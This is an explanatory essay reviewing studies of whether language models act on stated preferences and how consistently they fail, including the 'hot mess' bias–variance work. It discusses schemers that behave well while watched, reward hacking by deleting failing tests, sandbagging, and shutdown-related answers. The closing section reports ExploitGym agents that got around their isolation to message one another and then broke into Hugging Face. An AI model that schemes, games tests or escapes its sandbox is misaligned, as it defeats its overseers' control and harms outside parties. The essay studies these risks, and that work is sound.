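The most direct test is to promise a model an outcome it ranks highly and see whether it does better work. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 9B. The outcomes covered four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various US policies.

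The models' stated preferences were very orderly. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain. Most rankings were unsurprising, such as more lives over fewer. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, models also placed a much higher value on people from sub-Saharan Africa than on Western Europeans, and on atheists and Muslims than on Christians.

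Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and postmortems of computer system failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each piece was for a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a high- or low-ranked outcome if the work won. For every combination of model, task and domain, the researchers sampled 75 pairs of outcomes, which gave 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie.

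Zhou and Ackerman also tried three other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference when there was one.

| Comparison | Share of untied pairs won by the first version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
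| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, and the "world-class" label improved it in 10.

The effort appeal also made essays about 17 words longer on average and postmortems about 66 words longer. The high-ranked outcomes produced no difference in length, vocabulary or quality ratings that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of measures.

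The models had room to improve, since the appeal for effort had easily beaten a neutral prompt in which the sponsor would fund care at a children's hospital. When the researchers compared work for high-ranked outcomes with work for that same neutral prompt, the high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time. Switching on reasoning for the essay task didn't help either. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger effects, although the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%.

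### How much the null result can show

The judges declared ties in more than half of the high–low comparisons, leaving 3,865 pairs with a winner, or about 138 for each combination of model and task. With so few pairs, and a correction for testing 28 combinations at once, a combination needed a win rate of about 63% to count as positive. The finding that 0 of 28 combinations were positive therefore doesn't rule out modest effects in particular models.

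The pooled figure is better evidence. Even if the true value were at the top of its interval, 53.6%, the high-ranked outcome would produce the better text in about 25% of all pairs and the worse text in about 21%, so any general effect on writing quality is small. This is strong evidence against the idea that these models maximise the utilities the survey measured, because writing a better essay doesn't use up anything a model would obviously want to save.

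Writing a good essay is a narrow kind of behaviour, though. Zhou and Ackerman also report no reliable advantage on tests with right answers, including maths and coding, or in small checks on image generation. In every test, a model could bring about the outcome only by producing better work in reply to a prompt. It couldn't spend money, mislead anyone or choose a different job, so the experiment doesn't test the dangerous means described in premise 3. The prompts also told the model to focus solely on the topic and not to mention the sponsor, which may have encouraged it to ignore the promise. The researchers didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

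Harmful outcomes made the models' work worse, most of all for grant abstracts, where the version with a harmful outcome won only 29.9% of the time. The team had already removed outright refusals, so the models sometimes did a poorer job without refusing. A consequence that a sponsor promises can evidently affect a model's work.

It's less clear that a preference explains the poor work on harmful causes. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and didn't take them from the models' own rankings, so the poor work may be a weak form of refusal. The policy domain offers a partial check, since the models' lowest-ranked outcomes there included a nationwide ban on abortion and a wider death penalty. Larger utility gaps didn't reliably improve the work there either. This suggests that a model's low ranking of an outcome isn't enough to worsen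 its work, and that training against specific harms matters more. Including the harmful causes in the original survey would be a better test, because it would show whether the lowest-ranked causes produced the worst work.

### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested a wider range of behaviours in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* and found that some do follow stated preferences. They used five unnamed frontier models and 72 entities to which a user might donate.

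Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of entities five times and ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 means identical order). In separate conversations, the team asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to, and how to divide $100,000 among the 36.

The advice matched the rankings closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for choices between two entities and 0.80 to 0.91 for dividing the money. No prompt told the models to follow their own preferences, although the question about two entities acknowledged that the decision was subjective.

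Advising someone on which cause to support is much closer to stating a preference than writing an essay for a sponsor is. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same general sense of which causes are good. The advice still has real effects when many people ask for it, whether or not the model wants anything.

Refusals are more interesting because models are not asked to express their preferences by refusing. The team repeated the donation questions without the techniques they had used to discourage refusals, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

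The reasons models gave for refusing also changed. Three of the models described the choice as a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, and in 96–99% of those involving the most-preferred quarter, where appeals to neutrality almost disappeared. A user can't detect this pattern from a single refusal.

But the preference may not cause the refusals. If developers train a model to be careful about controversial organisations, it might both rank them low and avoid recommending them. Slama and colleagues note that their correlational results don't establish causes.

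### Accuracy and longer tasks

The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues tested the quality of the models' work. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and told the models that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity.

Across 9,427 questions per entity, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred. The team had decided before running the test that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence. One model refused these questions more often for entities it disliked, another refused more often for entities it liked, and two never refused.

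The team also gave the models tools and longer jobs: 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They found no significant difference in performance between each model's five favourite entities and its five least favourite. They warn that the test could have missed small effects, which is a serious limit. Each model made 1,325 GAIA attempts and 400 Cybench attempts for each group of entities. If models solve about 70% of the tasks and the attempts are independent, gaps below roughly 3.5 points on GAIA and 6 points on Cybench could easily be due to chance, so the test would not detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

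Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may suppress a preference that would otherwise show, in which case it could reappear in an ambiguous situation. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text, which never guided action. Weakening the helpfulness training should strengthen the effect only if the first explanation is right. The team kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results don't cover a model that deliberately works out how to favour an entity. They also did not directly measure sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

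### Principles against scenarios

Other researchers have compared what models endorse in general with what they choose in particular situations. They report large gaps, but the size of these gaps depends partly on how closely the general question matches the specific one.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas. They asked each one in ten wordings to find which principle a model favoured, then gave the model specific scenarios. They measured deviation as the change in the probability of following that principle between the general question and the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1.0, which means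 its preference reversed completely.

Some of these reversals aren't contradictions. GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then chose to have a car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, but agreeing to one death for five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two.

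Another question was whether people prioritise looks over money when they choose partners. GPT said yes. Playing a man, Peter, it picked the more attractive partner, but playing a woman, Kate, it picked the richer one. The general question was about what people do, so GPT's answer expressed a belief about people, not a preference of its own. It is more worrying that GPT explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned her sex, although swapping the sexes was the only change.

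Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that how far stated and revealed preferences differ depends on how researchers elicit them, and criticise the heavy reliance on forced choices between two options. For example, Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of their general questions, even though the format required a choice. Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, defends forced choice in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences* but objects to scenarios that cast the model as a person like Peter.

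Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a much larger test. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and asked models about 56 values in each of the 132 resulting situations. A model first rated its agreement with a value such as loyalty, then separately chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

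The two answers disagreed in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues describe the gaps as alarming, partly because of low F1 scores (1 is a perfect match). The best model, GPT-4o mini, averaged 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.179. But they also note that F1 scores tend to be low here because models agree with 70–80% of the values, and that random answers would score about 0.3. Mismatch rates are easier to interpret. If a model rejected a quarter of the values in each test and its two answers were unrelated, they would disagree 37.5% of the time. All seven models disagreed much less often than that.

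GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 also had mismatches in mostly opposite directions. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed with a value and then chose the behaviour that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a value and then chose the behaviour that rejected it in 903 of 1,106 cases. In an example from the dataset, a model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them rather than show them unwavering support, a choice many loyal people would make. Human annotators also judged only 88% of a sample of the described behaviours to be correct expressions of the value, so errors in the dataset may account for some of the mismatches.

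In both studies, the "action" is a choice between two written options, and the choice has no consequences. The results therefore add to what we know about framing sensitivity, but they are weak evidence of what a model would do with a tool or a budget.

### Choices that cost something

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to the kind of test the forum objector wanted. To study how to measure the welfare of AI systems, if AI systems have any, they asked three Claude models in several open-ended ways what they would most like to talk about. They then put each model in a virtual environment with four rooms. One held letters on the topics the model had named, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move freely.

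In some sessions the researchers charged the model to enter a room, 20 coins for the one with its favourite topics and 2 for the one with the criticism, from a budget of 200. In other sessions they paid the model to enter, 2 coins for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. An agent that cared only about coins would choose the criticism room, and one that cared only about its favourite topics would ignore the coins.

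Across 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what the models said they liked and what they did, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. They also asked the models to rate their own wellbeing, and the ratings generally changed when they altered the prompt without changing its meaning. So a model can give unstable answers on a questionnaire and still make fairly stable choices about how to spend its time. The evidence is limited, though, because choosing to read letters on a topic is close to choosing to talk about it, the coins existed only inside the experiment, and all three models came from Anthropic.

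A judge of finished essays would also miss persistence. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. This is the best evidence against reading Zhou and Ackerman's result as a general rule. It is also compatible with the null results on GAIA and Cybench, because an agent can keep trying longer without solving more problems. The analysis covers 50 runs, minus refusals, and a difference between recipients doesn't by itself show that persistence follows the model's full ranking.

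Games with payoffs give a less favourable result. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted preferences to models' survey-style answers and used them to predict behaviour in the final round of several games, when there is no later round to plan for. The predictions covered a player's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Predictions and behaviour differed most consistently on the model's own payoff. This matters for premise 3 because a model's own payoff is the closest thing in these games to acquiring resources.

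### Where the ranking shows up

Language models' donation advice closely follows their stated preferences, as do their refusals to give that advice. Some models' choice of conversation topics also follows them. The quality of essays, translations and reports doesn't detectably vary with these preferences. Accuracy on reading questions varies with them by less than a percentage point, and only in some models. Persistence may prove to follow stated preferences as closely as donation advice does.

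The most likely explanation is that a ranking affects a model's behaviour when the task requires the model to evaluate the things ranked. A question about where to donate requires this, but an essay on another subject doesn't, even if the prompt includes a sponsor's promise. If so, a ranking works more like knowledge that a model applies when it is relevant than like a desire that makes it try harder.

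If a model's ranking of nationalities or charities doesn't make it work harder, an orderly ranking is less reason for alarm. Contradictions that appear when the questions are reworded are also a weaker objection to the risk argument, because they don't show that the model would be bad at pursuing a goal its user had given it. But the model's advice could still change with the wording of a question.

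But many jobs for agents consist of evaluating options. An agent that allocates a relief budget or decides which patients to call first has to rank outcomes, and a preference that never affects its effort could still affect who gets the money. None of these experiments had an agent make that kind of decision with real tools and without being asked about its preferences, so the most relevant behaviour is still largely untested.

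## Measurements of how consistently models fail

Researchers have also examined premise 1 by studying how models fail. If a capable system were pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, its failures should be consistent, because each one would serve that goal. If repeated attempts at one task go wrong in different ways, a hidden goal is a less likely explanation.

### The hot mess theory

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He noted that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, and that they constantly sabotage themselves. He also argued that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and that it should get harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

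He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The models were ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence rank.

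The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the coherence question differently. It required them to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

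Readers objected that the first two parts favour simple things. An oak tree does well on them because it is easy to describe. But a thirsty oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever, while a rat might learn to. Only the third part measures whether an agent works against itself, and a complicated agent with many goals can do well on that. Intelligent agents also act in more kinds of situation, so an observer may mistake variety for inconsistency. Sohl-Dickstein similarly worried that crows might look less coherent than sea anemones only because people understand less of what crows do.

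The result for organisations may also come from how people make lists. An organisation can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, so famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in organisations generally.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also acknowledged that a smarter agent could be less coherent and still more effective, because greater capability can outweigh wasted effort, as with the system that spends 30% of its effort working against itself. So even if the hot mess theory is correct, it wouldn't show that smarter systems are safer. The survey mostly shows that several scientists more readily describe simple things as coherent.

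### Bias and variance

A footnote to the 2023 post suggested an easier measurement, which is whether an AI's mistakes come mostly from bias or from variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. They published the paper in January 2026 and it also appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

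The method is to ask a model the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its typical answer and the right one, and variance is how far its individual answers stray from the typical one. For squared errors, the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two models are each asked three times for 17 × 24, which is 408. One answers 398, 400 and 402. Its average is 400, so its bias² is 64, and its variance is about 2.7. The other answers 388, 414 and 428. Its average is 410, so its bias² is only 4, but its variance is about 275. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error (bias² plus variance), which gives 4% for the first model and 99% for the second. For a set of questions, it is the summed variance divided by the summed error.

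Because error-incoherence is a share, it doesn't depend on how often a model fails.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 90% |

Model 2 has nine times the error-incoherence of Model 1, but its error is a hundred times smaller and its variance about eleven times smaller. It would therefore be the better choice for an agent that has to finish a long job.

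A widely read critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, used an example like this to argue that the word "incoherence" was misleading. Readers take an incoherent system to be one that can't pursue any goal, but Model 2 could be extremely good at pursuing goals. By the same measure, a broken model that gives one fixed answer to every question is perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that Model 2 is still preferable, because when it does pursue something unintended, it probably won't pursue the same thing across copies or over time. That is a fair point about the last 0.001 of error, but most of the reassurance comes from the error being small.

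### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The experiments needed tasks with a clear target, since bias is only defined relative to one.

| Task | What the model had to do | What counted as error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Probability placed on wrong options |
| MMLU | Answer school-to-professional exam questions | Wrong answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software problems using tools | Unit tests that the code failed |
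| Model-written safety questions | Say how it would respond to being shut down, retrained and so on | Departure from the answer labelled safe |
| Synthetic optimiser | Imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical bowl | Distance from the lowest point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers ran each model on each question at least 30 times. On the two exams, they also varied the worked examples shown before each question, so part of the variance on the exams is sensitivity to context.

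Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. They sorted questions by the model's average reasoning length, split them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length on GPQA, on the safety questions and on SWE-bench, where they measured length in actions instead of words.

Some critics called this obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and there's no reason for a consistent wrong goal to show up more on them. But mistakes can be consistent too. A model with a misconception about chemistry could give the same wrong answer 30 times. Harder questions might have exposed more misconceptions, which would have raised the bias.

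A more serious problem is that the questions that prompt long reasoning may also be the ones that produce incoherent errors. The team partly dealt with this by splitting the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. A critic replied that a property of the questions could still explain this. Suppose a familiar rule quickly suggests answer A, while the cases for B and C each take several steps to build. Short replies will then nearly all give A, and long ones will be spread over A, B and C, whatever model is answering. In the data, this would look the same as long reasoning making a model's answers less consistent.

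In the closest thing to a causal test, the researchers used settings that let models reason for longer. Accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas incoherence should have risen if length itself scattered the answers. A long reply is therefore better evidence that the question was hard for the model than that longer reasoning made the answers worse.

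Only the study's safety questions concern the kind of behaviour that premise 3 describes. Asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposed answers on almost every attempt, though the team picked that example because its variance was among the highest. When they removed the answer options, they had no labelled target and could measure only how much the replies differed, using a program that converts text to numbers representing its meaning. The replies generally differed more after longer reasoning, but some of that variation may be in detail and phrasing rather than position.

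### Do larger models fail less consistently?

The evidence on how model size affects incoherence is weaker. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

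*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" abstract emphasises the settings where larger models do worse. In most of the experiments, error-incoherence fell with size or didn't change, and Gemma 3's fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. One of the researchers answered that two of the three main comparisons, the 2023 survey and the synthetic optimiser, show a robust rise with size, and only the exam results are mixed. But the raters' disagreement suggests that the survey measures something other than error-incoherence, so the evidence for a rise comes largely from the synthetic optimiser.

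In that experiment, the team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 20,000 paths that an optimising program took toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each then took 2,048 steps of its own from thousands of starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that a model learns the right objective faster than it learns to carry out a long sequence of actions reliably. Model 1 and Model 2 in the example above could be a small and a large network of this kind.

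This is a clean result about very small networks, but the interpretation is doubtful. A small network that stalls far from the lowest point counts as biased, even though it stalls because it lacks skill, not because it is optimizing for a different target. The experiment can't show whether a model would learn the wrong goal, because the training data contained only the right one. The networks also ran at temperature 0, so the variance must come from differences between starting points.

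### What the measure is sensitive to

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) identified a technical problem with the formula for error-incoherence. The main version uses logarithms of probabilities, and its "typical answer" is a kind of average that falls almost entirely on the option the model picks most often. If that option is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and almost all of the error counts as variance, however often the model errs.

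The effect is easy to see in made-up sets of 30 attempts at a question whose correct answer is A. The team also computed a Brier version, which uses squared differences between probabilities and an ordinary average.

| A (correct) | B | C | Main version | Brier version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 14 | 0 | 99% | 53% |
| 14 | 16 | 0 | 87% | 47% |
| 0 | 16 | 14 | 46% | 25% |
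| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the model makes the same mistake every time it errs, yet the main version of the measure scores its errors as almost pure noise. The measure depends on whether the model's answer varies, not on whether its mistakes resemble each other.

Partial learning could explain the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions. A small model that gives the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0%, while a larger one that has partly learned the answer and gets it right 16 times has an error-incoherence of 99%. The fall on easy questions could come from mistakes in the answer keys, which the researchers assumed had none. If a key is wrong, a strong model that keeps giving the true answer is marked wrong each time, which counts as bias.

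*An Investigation of Model Coherence* reports, as Hägele and colleagues did, that their measure is higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But four alternative measures are lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family tested, so the claim that larger models fail less consistently seems to depend on the formula. The criticism applies less directly to the main results for Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's models on the science questions, because those models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. Hägele and colleagues also report that the Brier version of their measure gives qualitatively similar results.

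On SWE-bench, a unit test's error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, equals its pass rate. Each run either passes or fails, so if the test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p. A test that the agent passes nine times in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, even if the same bug causes every failure.

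The researchers found that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where agents took more actions, meaning that a greater share of the failures involved tests that the agents sometimes passed. Random slips at a constant rate would not by themselves explain this. They would make agents fail longer tasks more often, which would lower p and, by the same arithmetic, error-incoherence.

### Schemers and badly chosen goals

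Critics also accused the paper of assuming away the most worrying kind of system, a schemer, which behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue another goal later. One of the researchers replied that schemers fit the framework easily, because consistently bringing about an outcome that people don't want is a form of bias.

That is true of a schemer's harmful acts, but those may not appear in the data. A schemer has no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so it would answer as well as it could. Its remaining mistakes would be ordinary slips with high variance, so exam results would not distinguish it from a friendly model that is sometimes careless. The measure could detect a schemer only when the schemer had something to gain and didn't expect anyone to notice.

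A defender of the paper gave a better reason for thinking that it bears on scheming. According to one influential theory of AI risk, a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. If so, a system in an unfamiliar situation should competently do the wrong thing. Its failures should then be consistent, because competent agents rarely act at random. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against the theory, though the defender considered this evidence extremely weak. It is weaker still when the failures are on exam questions, which offer no other goal for a competent system to pursue.

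Randomness isn't always a defect either. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose moves unpredictably, so a good player's moves have high variance by design. A writer who asks a model for ten plots also wants them to differ.

The researchers point out the most important limit themselves. They split bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because everyone wants the right answer to an exam question. Where the training objective is poorly specified, they worry that the second gap would come to dominate the error, since the variance and the first gap both shrink as models improve.

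If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it discovers that deleting a failing test also earns the reward, better training makes it delete tests more reliably. Its failures, judged by what the developers wanted, become more consistent as it gets more capable. This is called reward hacking, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on it deserves relatively more attention. Their conclusion is sensible, but much of the original danger remains, because Premise 3 requires only a goal that is wrong for people, and a goal that the developers rewarded by mistake would qualify.

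### How much can error correction remove?

Combining several attempts, known as ensembling, reduces variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of attempts in a group, and the bias didn't change.

If a model has bias² of 0.02 and variance of 0.08, variance makes up 80% of its error. Averaging groups of eight independent answers reduces the variance to 0.01, a third of the remaining error. With groups of 32, the variance is 0.0025, or 11% of the remaining error. Total error has then fallen from 0.10 to 0.0225, and nearly all of what remains is consistent.

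The researchers doubt that this helps agents much, because an agent usually can't return to where it started and try again. They are right about irreversible actions such as sending money or deleting a database, but much of an agent's work is reversible. It can draft several plans and keep the best, or write code in a copy of the project and run the tests before changing anything that matters. Developers have good reason to do this wherever it works, because it improves the product. The errors left in the finished product may then be more consistent than those of the model alone, which weakens the forecast that future failures will mostly look like accidents.

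Some variance may also have specific causes that developers can fix. An agent might read at the start of a job that it must not touch the customer database, then lose track of this after thousands of steps. It might also never have looked for the warning, or have weighed it and gone ahead. One proposal for telling these causes apart is to rerun the failed cases, repeating the crucial information just before the harmful step in some runs and prompting the agent to ask for more information in others. Failures that persist under both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The person who proposed this expects lost information to explain most of the variance in long tasks, which is plausible but untested.

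### What the researchers revised

In a comment on the critique, one of the researchers accepted that calling the phenomenon "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The comment also listed two properties that matter for safety but that the study hadn't measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run point the same way. Premise 3 depends on the second property. An agent that picks a different harmful aim in each run, but sticks to it until the run ends, would have high error-incoherence and could still do a lot of damage.

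Hägele and colleagues then rewrote the accompanying blog post. They now call the measure "error incoherence" and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, instead of "evidence". They changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent. They also replaced a paragraph warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with one on the limits of the framework. It is a pity they dropped the warning, since both paragraphs were true.

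Other parts of the paper changed less. The abstract still uses the word "incoherence" and still predicts more incoherent behaviour as capable systems take on harder tasks. The paper also keeps an argument that critics mocked, which is that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems optimise a fixed objective. The same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those without difficulty. One of the researchers agreed with the comparison and said the point was that developers have to work hard for any useful property. Developers are working hard for this property, though, for the commercial reasons already described.

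### Longer tasks and steadier preferences

Another commenter on the critique asked how anyone could think that agents become less coherent as they become more capable when the industry is racing to score higher on METR's measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

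*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is about sixty times longer. The horizon had doubled roughly every 89 days since 2024. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a correction that lowers recent values by up to 20%, which barely affects a trend this steep. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

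An agent can't complete a day-long task without sticking to the task's goal, so these figures are strong evidence that coherence within a task has increased. They are not evidence that a model has goals of its own, because the task supplies the goal. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, and an agent still fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon.

Time horizons can grow even if models' errors stay random. If an agent's only flaw is a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of a random slip that ruins the job, it will complete a 693-step task half the time. If its successor's chance of a slip is 1 in 2,000, it will complete a 1,386-step task half the time. The horizon has doubled, but the failures are as random as before. One of the researchers said in reply to critics that developers work very hard to reduce the overall error rate but apply no meaningful pressure to how the remaining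 errors divide between bias and variance.

Success at longer tasks matters more to the coherence argument than how models fail. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks can carry out longer plans, including harmful ones, and the pattern of its remaining failures is weak evidence of what it does when it succeeds.

The finding that longer reasoning goes with scattered errors is compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' result that switching reasoning on made GPT-5.4's stated preferences more orderly. Switching reasoning on is like giving a model a larger reasoning budget, which made errors slightly more consistent for most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. Errors become more scattered when a model reasons for unusually long under a fixed setting, often because the question is hard. Also, error-incoherence compares repeated answers to one question against a correct answer, while the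 preference ladders compare answers to different questions that have no correct answer. The ladder trials ran at temperature 0, so there was hardly any variation between repeated attempts.

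## What tested and deployed agents have done

Models have more opportunity to pursue goals in ordinary use and open-ended tests than when answering exam questions, so records of these settings are closer to the situation described in the argument for AI risk. These records can show whether an agent kept to one aim during an episode and whether the same aim appeared in other runs. Both should be true if the model has a fixed goal of its own.

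### The values Claude shows in conversation

The largest record of ordinary use comes from Anthropic. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make judgements instead of just reporting facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held steadily to its goal in the trading simulation, was the model in 91% of the original 700,000 conversations.

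To protect privacy, a copy of Claude read the conversations and labelled the values in each reply. A value was any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide the reply. For example, if a user complained that their job wasn't what they expected and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked.

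The team found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, and many of these depended on the subject. Claude brought up healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events.

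Huang and colleagues found that even the common values varied widely in frequency across tasks. Transparency was the steadiest, yet the standard deviation of its frequency was still 1.23 times the mean. Much of this variation may come from some tasks being far more common than others.

The values that recur mostly describe how Claude works. A model can be clear and thorough in every conversation without favouring any particular state of the world, so these values give it no reason to seek power. The counts also don't rank the values, because they don't show which one Claude would give up for another. The closest evidence of a ranking comes from the 3.0% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user's values, typically because the user wanted harmful or unethical content. Claude then appealed to values such as harm prevention, which seem to set a fairly stable limit on its helpfulness.

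Claude also takes some of its values from the user. It expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported that value, and in 1.2% when it strongly resisted it. The researchers acknowledge that Claude might identify helpfulness too readily in its own replies. The bigger limit for this question is that the user supplies the aim and can correct Claude at every turn, so the study provides little evidence about what a model does when it works alone for days.

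### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. A large group later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

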